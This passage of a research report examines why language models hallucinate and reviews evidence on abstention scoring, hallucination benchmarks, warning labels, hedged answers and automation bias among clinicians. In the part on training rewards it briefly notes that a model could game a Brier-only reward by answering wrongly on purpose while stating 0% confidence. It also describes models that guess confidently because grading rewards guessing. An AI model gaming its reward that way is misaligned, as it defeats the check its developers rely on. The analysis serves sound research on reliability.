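| B: 70 right, low confidence on most errors | 70 | 54 | 48 |
| C: 90 right, always states 90% | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| D: 70 right, always states 95% | 70 | 40 | −20 |

Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for B's ability to flag its errors. With a 50% target, B gains 14 points by declining the 40 doubtful questions, but D's maker gains nothing by lowering D's stated confidence to 70%, because D still answers everything. With a 75% target, lowering D's confidence raises its score from −20 to 0, because D never reaches the target and so declines every question. That score is fair, since D is then harmless but also useless.

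The result depends heavily on the penalty. Ideally the penalty would match the harm errors do, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm varies with the question, the use and the user. The chatbot in the economic example earned $2 for a right answer and did $50 of harm with a wrong one, a ratio of 25 that corresponds to a target of about 96%. A benchmark with a 50% target would reward that chatbot for many answers that do more harm than good.

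Stating a target reduces this problem. A model that adjusts to the target it is given can do well at all of them, and testers can check whether it adjusts by comparing its accuracy and error rates at different targets. Kalai and colleagues call this adjustment behavioural calibration. They want the targets added to the benchmarks developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when the main leaderboards all reward guessing.

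"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a sound proof about guessing, but its account of why models still guess is an inference, because the paper doesn't compare models trained with and without a penalty for wrong answers. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, and blaming leaderboards is convenient for a developer, which can choose its own training rewards whatever the leaderboards do.

### Training a model to admit doubt

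OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* shows that a developer may have to give up little accuracy to reduce errors. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The newer model made about a third as many errors, but it scores slightly lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

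If o4-mini had withdrawn 51 of every 100 answers at random, it would have lost about 12 right ones. The newer model had only 2 fewer right answers than o4-mini, so it mostly declined questions it would otherwise have got wrong, which is closer to model B's behavior than to model A's. The two models may also differ in what they know, so abstention may not explain the whole difference.

Developers can reward abstention directly in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.3, the model does best by answering only when it has more than a 30% chance of being right. The reward for abstaining then plays the same role as the confidence target. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested such rewards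 on several models and datasets, including one of mathematics problems. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. First training a model on examples of abstention could also help it decline more of the questions it should, but this had to be done carefully.

A developer can also reward the probability that a model states. Kalai and colleagues cite work of this kind by Damani, Puri and colleagues, who published *Beyond Binary Rewards* in 2025. A reward based on the Brier score alone would be dangerous, because a model could collect it in full by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0%. The reward needs to include a point for each right answer. Subtract the Brier penalty from that point, and a model that honestly states its chance p of being right can expect

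p − p(1 − p) = p².

The combined reward rises with p, so being right more often always raises a model's score. Model D scores 0.43, A 0.49, B 0.58 and C 0.81. Lowering D's stated confidence adds 0.06. Making A's answers as accurate as C's adds 0.32, about five times as much. A firm therefore still gains something under this reward by making its model sound less sure, but it gains much more by making the answers more accurate.

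### Benchmarks that penalise errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its authors work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Declining to answer doesn't change the score, so the scoring matches a confidence target of 50%.

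When the benchmark came out in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten nearly all of them. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43 on the same version of the test.

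Two models can reach similar net scores in very different ways. The table gives percentages of questions, some calculated from the published accuracy, net scores and hallucination rates. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and those for the revised test come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some rows do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

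| Test version | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54 | 41 | 5 | 13 |
| Original | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 43 |
| Revised, October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Revised, October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 |

Fable 5.1 declined only a few more questions than Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 30 points higher almost entirely because it answered more questions correctly, which is a straightforward improvement in reliability. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but declined far more often when it was uncertain. About 7% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 24% for Fable 5.1.

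Fable 5.1 scores 9 points higher than Carbon when errors carry no penalty, but Carbon scores 8 points higher under AA-Omniscience's penalty of 1 point per error. With a penalty of 3 points and the same answers, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. They would tie at a penalty of roughly half a point, so Carbon's caution is worth the right answers it gives up whenever an error does more harm than a right answer does good.

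Anthropic's recent models have become more likely to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on the original test and found that accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. For every 100 questions, the newer model gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score stayed level. Users for whom a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good would have been better off with the older model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* likewise attributes Opus 5's hallucination rate of 50% to its tendency to answer even when uncertain.

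The hallucination rate is no better than calibration as a target on its own. On the original test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, because it declined or only partly answered 99% of the questions it did not get right. A model that knows hardly anything can get a low rate this way.

Some mainstream rankings now count errors. Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 10% of its Intelligence Index on AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% on avoiding hallucination. If the second part is 100 minus the hallucination rate, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 10.3 index points from the two parts and Fable 5.1 about 8.4. If the whole 15% went to accuracy, Fable 5.1 would lead by 1.4 points. Such differences matter to developers because leading models are often only a point or two apart. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Carbon stood at 60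 in November and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. The Artificial Analysis Decision Index also includes a multiple-choice test with an option to decline.

The complaint that leaderboards reward only guessing is less true than it was in 2025. But accuracy still has twice the weight of avoiding hallucination in the main index, and most of the rest of the index measures whether models complete tasks. Automatic tests that look for an exact match can also mark a valid answer wrong because its wording is missing from the answer key, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out.

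### Would users leave a chatbot that declines?

Customers may not reward "I don't know" even if a benchmark does, and a common argument against heavy abstention is that they would switch to a competitor that always answers. How much business a firm would lose depends on whether its users can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose model B declines the 40 questions on which it has low confidence, withholding 27 wrong answers and 13 right ones. If users can tell which answers are right and pay only for those, the firm loses payment for 13 of its 70 right answers, or 19%. If users can't tell, and value any confident answer, the firm loses business on all 40. Abstention is therefore least profitable where errors are hardest to notice, which is also where users need it most.

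An unsure model sometimes has options between a full answer and silence. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, asking a question and leaving out doubtful details. A model unsure of a date can say "Sometime in autumn" rather than "September 30". Web search should also reduce the number of questions a model has to decline, although right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search fails.

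Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested part of the argument about users. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the 455 who passed checks for bots, attention and understanding of the instructions. Each person made eight personal finance decisions on topics like credit cards and retirement planning. For each decision, they chose an option, saw a message from an AI adviser, and could then change their choice. Participants never found out whether they or the AI had been right.

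One group got AI advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its advice was likely to help, and it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. For the last two decisions, both groups got advice under the same rules, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

Occasional abstention raised acceptance of advice among people who thought themselves good with money, but not among everyone else. Among the 115 people with the highest opinion of their own financial skill, acceptance was 38.2% with constant advice and 53.3% with occasional abstention. Among the other 340, it was 73.4% with constant advice and 68.1% with abstention, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the two effects is statistically significant. People's response to abstention depended on how skilled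 they believed they were, and their actual accuracy on the first attempt did not predict it.

Among the confident participants, abstention seems to have prevented a decline. When their first choice was poor, those who got constant advice accepted 56.7% of recommendations early on and 41.4% later. Among those whose adviser sometimes abstained, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. They also reported about 20% less mental effort. Wolczynski and colleagues propose that weighing every recommendation tires confident people, and that abstention gives them a rest. However, they estimate that the reduced effort explains only a small part of the increase in acceptance, about 2 percentage points.

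The AI withheld advice at random, and all the advice it gave was sound. This design separates people's reaction to abstention from the benefit of better advice, but it leaves out the main reason to abstain, which is to hold back answers that are likely to be wrong. Because the advice was always sound, accepting more of it did no harm, but with a real chatbot some of the additional acceptance would be overreliance.

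The results give a firm that sells to professionals a modest reason to think that abstention could keep customers engaged. They are less encouraging for a mass-market chatbot, because most of its users ask questions they don't know the answers to. However, the experiment can't show whether users would leave, because the sessions lasted about 15 minutes and participants had no other adviser. Earlier studies that Wolczynski and colleagues review found that people dislike it when a chatbot refuses for safety reasons, but people who dislike a refusal may not cancel their subscriptions.

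### Confidence that users never see

Testers can calculate a good Brier score from internal probabilities that a model's users never see. Suppose model B's answers all sound equally sure, although internally it assigns 95% to some and 32.5% to others. Those internal probabilities have a Brier score of 0.116. A user who believes each answer is 95% likely to be right gets no benefit from them, because that user's beliefs match the probabilities model D stated and have D's score of 0.2725.

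Steyvers and colleagues measured this difference. According to a summary by their university, UC Irvine (2025), they distinguished a calibration gap from a discrimination gap. The calibration gap is the difference between how accurate people think a model's answers are and how accurate the model's own confidence suggests they are. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model can tell right answers from wrong ones and how well its users can. These gaps correspond roughly to calibration error and resolution, with users' beliefs in place of the model's statements.

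Each of the 301 participants judged answers to 40 exam questions. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers began the answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", depending on the model's internal confidence.

The improvement came from matching the words to the model's confidence in each answer. A firm that put "I am not sure" in front of every answer could lower users' average confidence and so narrow the calibration gap, but this would not narrow the discrimination gap. To find out which a firm has done, testers would have to ask users how likely each answer is to be right, then compare their estimates for right and wrong answers.

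## Experiments on warnings and lowered expectations

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied whether warnings on consumer products change what people do. Michael Wogalter, a leading researcher, described the path from a warning to safer behaviour as a chain. People have to notice the warning, read it, understand it, believe it and care enough to act on it, and the warning fails if they miss any of these steps.

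Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, examined how people respond to warnings. Cox, Wogalter and colleagues (1997), in *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?*, compared people's behaviour with and without a warning and found that warnings made behaviour safer on average. Argo and Main (2004), in *Meta-Analyses of the Effectiveness of Warning Labels*, analysed attention, comprehension, recall, judgement and compliance separately, since a label can succeed at one and fail at another. They found that compliance depended partly on how much effort it required.

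Following a chatbot's notice to "check important info" takes much more effort than following a warning such as "wear eye protection", which requires one easy action. Users have to decide what is important, find another source and work out whether it or the chatbot is right, then repeat this for the next answer. People also get used to warnings that turn out to be unnecessary, which is known as alarm fatigue. If a chatbot gets 4% of its answers wrong, users who obey the notice will find nothing wrong 24 times out of 25.

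A review by Blanchard and colleagues divides users' responses to AI answers in a similar way. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, which can fail even when someone tries. The review treats both as separate from reliance, because people can doubt an answer and still use it, or reject it without finding anything wrong. All 18 studies in its summary table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. When a warning has no effect, researchers therefore often can't tell whether people missed it, disbelieved it or checked the answer badly. Of the measures the review covers, general warnings are among the easiest for a firm to adopt and have the weakest and most mixed results.

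### The standard notice

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that explained why the other diagnosis was correct, after which they could change their answer. Only one of the two groups saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" displayed prominently with the feedback.

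Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it. The article's title slightly overstates this result, because the estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a warning that halves the odds of a change or one that more than doubles them. The students were also sceptical to begin with, giving the advice about half the weight that people typically give advice in experiments of this kind, so the warning had little trust to reduce. And because the researchers wrote signs of both diagnoses into every case, we can't tell from the trial whether a student who changed a diagnosis was making a mistake.

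The notice was no more effective with members of the public, who are less wary than these students. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had 603 Americans read an article. Most read a one-sided case for trickle-down economics written by ChatGPT. Some readers of the one-sided article then saw ChatGPT's own notice. Afterwards, all participants rated their agreement with statements about trickle-down economics and their trust in AI-generated information.

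The article changed people's opinions, and the notice did not detectably reduce its influence. The notice had no clear effect on trust either, although the evidence on that point is weaker. Another group first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems absorb human biases and sometimes produce outright falsehoods. These readers trusted AI-generated information less, but the article influenced them as much as people who had read no warning. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the readers did not know enough economics to find the flaws in the argument. If so, they accepted the warning but could not use it to judge the article.

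*Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on AI-written scientific information. The type of disclaimer had no effect on how people judged the text. In the third experiment, a basic disclaimer had no effect compared with no disclaimer, but longer ones raised credibility ratings, whether they described AI's strengths or its limitations. A firm that explains its product's weaknesses may therefore seem more credible, which benefits the firm but is not the purpose of a warning.

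### Rejecting bad advice and good advice

A disclaimer may have more effect if it appears in the answer itself. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 people online and gave each of them four hard problems. Two were logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar from a photograph. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

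One group saw plain advice, and a second saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". For a third group, the researchers highlighted words the model had given a low probability. The fourth group got advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out themselves.

The table covers only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. For the jars, following the advice means moving more than halfway towards it. The ratio is the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice, so it is 1 when people can't tell the two apart. Bo and colleagues calculated the ratio before rounding the percentages.

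| Task | Form of the advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSAT | Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| LSAT | Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| LSAT | Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| LSAT | Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |
| Jars | Plain | 80% | 61% | 1.32 |
| Jars | Disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 1.38 |
| Jars | Doubtful words highlighted | 80% | 58% | 1.37 |
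| Jars | Answer left unstated | 45% | 45% | 1.01 |

Each of the three measures reduced overreliance in at least one case, but that alone doesn't make them useful. In the last row, people followed both good and bad advice much less often than the group given plain advice, and they had stopped distinguishing between the two. Measuring only overreliance would have made this look like a success.

The disclaimer on the LSAT questions produced the best result in the table, because people followed bad advice less often without following good advice any less. This was the only statistically significant improvement in the ratio, and it was barely significant (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues made 36 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so one or two could be significant by chance. The disclaimer had no comparable effect on the jar estimates. None of the three measures significantly changed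 how well people did on either task after seeing the advice.

A classroom experiment found a similar hint of a benefit. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave students on a university database course a GPT-4 tutor for a graded assignment. About half of the 199 students who completed it had a tutor that ended its responses with a reminder to double-check them. The first question was so hard that the tutor often misled students. They scored lower on average after consulting it than before, but became more confident in their answers.

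Scores fell by 0.05 out of 1 among students who saw the reminders and by 0.14 among those who did not. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The reminders may have prevented some overreliance, but because the tutor was so poor on this question, the experiment provides little evidence about how often they would lead students to reject good advice.

### Hedged answers

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges instead of disclaimers. Each of the 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look up anything they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four of them right and four wrong. In two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in impersonal terms ("It's not clear, but it seems...").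 The researchers placed the hedges at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to have one.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |

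First-person hedges raised accuracy by nearly nine percentage points, almost enough to offset the drop caused by the AI. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could be due to chance. Most people who explained why the system hedged said it had trouble answering the question, but one thought the purpose was "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong".

The evidence is less clear on whether the hedges discouraged people from accepting right answers. The group with first-person hedges did no worse on the AI's right answers than the group without hedges. Within the hedged group, though, people made the correct choice on 92.2% of the right answers without a hedge and 89.2% of those with one. On the AI's wrong answers, they made the correct choice 43.6% of the time without a hedge and 52.0% with one. The comparison within the hedged group therefore suggests that a hedge leads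 to 3 fewer correct decisions per 100 right answers and about 8 more per 100 wrong answers.

Hedging helped on balance because half of the AI's answers were wrong. Hedging 1,000 such answers would gain users 42 correct decisions and lose them 15. But suppose that the chatbot from earlier sections, which gets 40 answers in 1,000 wrong, hedged every answer and each hedge had the same effect. Per 1,000 answers, its users would gain about 3 correct decisions and lose about 29. Hedging every answer would improve accuracy only if the chatbot were wrong more than about a quarter of the time. It might still be worthwhile for drug doses, where acting on a wrong answer can easily do nine times as much damage as rejecting a right one.

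These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, and people might respond differently to hedges from a more reliable system. But most experiments of this kind have the same general problem, because researchers include many wrong answers in order to have enough errors to study. This makes any measure that reduces reliance look better than it would on a product that is usually right.

A firm can avoid the losses on right answers by hedging only when its model is likely to be wrong. That requires hedges that reliably separate wrong answers from right ones, which the unprompted hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* did not do well. Even perfectly placed hedges would have a limited effect, because people in this experiment still chose wrongly in nearly half of the cases where a wrong answer carried a first-person hedge.

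### Warnings that say where to look

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people how well an AI system performed on particular kinds of cases. Their 225 participants used an AI to help them detect fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people catch more of the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was more accurate. Blanchard and colleagues count this among the more promising results in their review.

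Unlike these descriptions, a general warning doesn't have the second effect, because it gives people no reason to rely on the AI more for anything. The descriptions also take more work. A firm can post "AI can make mistakes" without testing anything, but it has to measure its model's performance on a certain kind of bird before it can say that the model misidentifies that kind. The firm can then use those measurements to decide what to fix first.

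Links to sources can help in a similar way by making answers easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI whose answers came with an explanation, links, both or neither. The table shows how often they submitted the AI's answer as their own.

| What came with the answer | AI was right | AI was wrong |
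| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People accepted bare answers more often when they were wrong because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Links alone raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. No general warning in these experiments clearly did both. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Many chatbots provide explanations and links together, and with both, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw only the answer.

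Most participants, 189 of 308, never clicked a link. When people clicked a link attached to a wrong answer, they reached the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they did not click. Clicking may not explain the whole difference, since the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Some participants treated the mere presence of links as a sign that the answer was credible. The links in this experiment mostly led to accurate and relevant pages, but a firm could gain the same credibility with irrelevant links that would not help anyone check the answer.

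In a second experiment with 620 people, Spearing and colleagues tested the most specific kind of warning, one that identifies a particular error. They followed a misleading article with a 77-word note, which stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of trickle-down economics. The note reduced the article's influence. A long general warning before the article again lowered trust in AI without significantly reducing the article's influence, although the difference between the effects of the note and the warning was too small to be conclusive. When readers received both, their opinions were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never seen the misleading arguments.

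A firm can't usually attach such a note to a chatbot's answer, because if it knew the answer was wrong, it could withhold the answer. But it could send corrections afterwards, as a carmaker issues a recall. For example, if the firm discovers that its chatbot has been giving out the wrong refund rule, it could tell the customers who received that answer.

Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the subject matter to test whether people scrutinise an answer more when they recognise its topic as risky. An experiment might give the same people questions about legal citations and shop opening hours, with a warning about citations. Without such a comparison, researchers can't say how much of the benefit of targeted warnings comes from knowing which topics are risky.

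### Do lower expectations pay?

The hedging experiment suggests that warnings can make customers less happy with the same product, which weakens a firm's commercial reason to use them in place of repairs. First-person hedges improved people's decisions but made them less willing to use the system. Impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness, but did not clearly improve decisions either. A firm that chose its wording to retain customers would pick the impersonal hedge, or none.

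Bo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in people's ratings. Participants rated the plain advice the most helpful and rated it lower when it came with a disclaimer, highlighting or an unstated answer. Satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy in general. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who used a language model to search for a car reported a better experience even when their decisions were less accurate. Customers who can't see the errors won't be more satisfied when a firm points them out.

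But preparing people for errors can make them more forgiving when the errors are easy to see. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) studied an assistant that detected meeting requests in emails with only 50% accuracy. They tried three ways of setting expectations: showing users the assistant's accuracy, giving examples of how it worked, and providing a slider to adjust how readily it detected a request. These techniques increased acceptance of the assistant although its accuracy stayed the same.

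That is the clearest case in these experiments of lowering expectations instead of fixing the assistant. The techniques are more informative than a notice that errors are possible, since people can learn from an accuracy figure how often to expect errors. Users could also see this assistant's mistakes. Someone who reads an email can tell whether it asks for a meeting, so users would soon have corrected expectations that were too high.

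Expectations also affect whether people try a product. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, had 260 people work with what they believed was an AI agent. A hidden human played the agent each time, without knowing how the researchers had described it. Some descriptions compared the agent to someone competent, such as an experienced butler, and others to someone much less competent, such as a toddler. People who expected less liked the agent better afterwards and were more willing to keep using it. But potential users, when asked which systems they wanted to try, favoured those whose metaphors suggested competence and warmth.

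Because bold claims attract customers and modest ones keep them from being disappointed, the most profitable approach may be to advertise a brilliant assistant and then lower expectations once people have signed up. This harms buyers, who learn about the limits only after choosing, and it gives a more reliable competitor no advantage at the moment of sale. However, the agent in this study performed as well as a person, so users with low expectations were pleasantly surprised. A product that performed like a toddler would produce fewer pleasant surprises.

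The tutor experiment showed how a firm can raise expectations by accident. Some students read a description of the tutor's goals and restrictions before using it, which made them expect more help from it. After using it, they lowered their helpfulness ratings by 1.28 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.83 among students who had read something unrelated. In the students' written comments, Bo and colleagues found more interest in guarantees of reliability, or at least in easier ways to verify answers, than in disclaimers, which leave the checking to students. One student wanted a guarantee that any mistakes in exams or assignments would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

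Links to sources are an exception to the conflict between helping users and pleasing them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people rated from 1 to 7 how far the AI gave them something they could act on. When they saw a right answer without an explanation, links raised the average rating from 2.6 to 4.9. When the answer was wrong, links raised it from 2.9 to 4.6, so people liked them almost as much. A firm thus has a good commercial reason to add links, but a much weaker one to make sure people use them.

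### Ten minutes with a new warning

All of these experiments measured how people responded to a warning they had just seen for the first time. Bo and colleagues' online participants saw advice on four problems, and half of them finished within ten minutes. The typical session in the hedging experiment lasted about 20 minutes. Bo and colleagues expect static disclaimers to work best on new or occasional users, and suggest that the effect might last longer if the wording varied or the disclaimers appeared only when errors were likely. None of these experiments followed people long enough to test this.

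The stakes were also small, since correct answers to the LSAT and jar problems could earn a participant at most 26 cents in bonuses. A patient who asks a chatbot about a worrying symptom has more reason to check the answer, but is also more likely to be frightened or in a hurry. The tutor experiment came closest to ordinary use, because students could question the tutor freely and their marks counted, but it covered only one assignment in an advanced computer science course.

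Some features of the designs probably made people more careful than they would be at home. Participants in the LSAT and jar experiment had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas many chatbot users ask first and never form an opinion. Other features made the warnings harder to follow. The disclaimer in that experiment told people to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources and gave them no way to ask the model follow-up questions, so they could only think again. In everyday use, a person who takes such a reminder seriously can look the answer up.

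The AI systems in these experiments are also several generations old, and in most of the experiments the researchers fixed the quality of the advice. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so users will more often find that a warning was unnecessary, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot. To find out how warnings affect a firm's decisions, researchers would need to vary the warnings across real customers for months and record errors, complaints and cancellations. Firms that run chatbots could do this most easily, since they already control what each customer sees.

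## Experiments on people checking AI output

A notice that tells users to check a chatbot's answers makes them the last safeguard against its errors. This works only if users can recognize wrong answers, and psychologists had reason to doubt that long before chatbots existed. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, and followed some of its wrong instructions although their other instruments contradicted it. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues examined this effect, known as automation bias, in medicine. Most of the best recent experiments have also been in medicine.

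### Specialists who get wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

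| Radiologists | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even the best group misread more than half of these mammograms. All three groups also disagreed with about one in five correct suggestions. The study compared ratings made with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same scans without AI.

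An AI can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes another mammography study. When the AI missed a cancer, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Readers can examine a false alarm and reject it, but nothing prompts them to examine a spot the AI left unmarked.

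False alarms seem to sway experts less. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans with and without an AI. False alarms reduced how often inexperienced readers called a scan unremarkable, from 19 of 30 readings to 7 of 30. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. With only 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence that experience protects people.

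Language models give reasons as well as ratings, which might make their errors easier to spot or more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% did so.

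Half of the physicians got sound recommendations. The other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the first group. The 76.1% average understates the effect of the errors because it includes the three cases without them. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group was right on about 62% of the cases with errors. Part of the difference between the groups may come from good advice helping the first group, but the trial can't show how much because it had no comparison group without access to ChatGPT.

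### Errors caught and right answers lost

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology textbooks and guidelines and cites the passages behind its answer. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw CORA's answer and had to judge whether each cited passage supported it before they could change their own. The physicians could not skip this check, whereas chatbot users can ignore a notice telling them to check the output.

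Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts are detailed enough to work out what happened when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

| Physician's answer was right | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) | All 736 decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before seeing CORA | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) | 521 (71%) |
| After seeing CORA | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) | 608 (83%) |

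When CORA was wrong, the physicians ended up with the right answer only about a third of the time. In 17 of the 92 decisions, they gave up a right answer. In another 44, they started with a wrong answer and never reached the right one. A person who doesn't know the answer can follow an instruction to check the AI's output and still miss the error.

The physicians also ended up wrong in 67 decisions where CORA had shown them the right answer, while their judgement saved 31 answers that CORA got wrong. They got 608 decisions right, but would have got 644 right if they had accepted every answer from CORA. Exam questions give equal weight to lost and saved answers. The results show that scepticism can introduce errors, but they don't mean that hospitals should drop the physician, who does much more than answer multiple-choice questions.

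The citations influenced both kinds of mistake. Among physicians who were wrong when CORA was right, 77% switched to its answer if they thought a citation supported it, compared with 34% if they thought none did. Among those who were right when CORA was wrong, 23 of 25 kept their answer if they thought no citation supported CORA, but only 8 of 23 kept it if they thought one did. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can concern the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer. These comparisons group cases by the physicians' own ratings of the citations, so the groups may differ in other ways too, and they are small. Still, the result weakens the case for links from the previous section, where links alone helped members of the public reject wrong answers, because people can rely on a citation instead of scrutinizing the answer.

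### When the AI is better than its user

CORA's users would have done better if they had trusted it more, because it was more accurate than they were. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that experiments with different scoring could be compared. On average, people working with an AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone.

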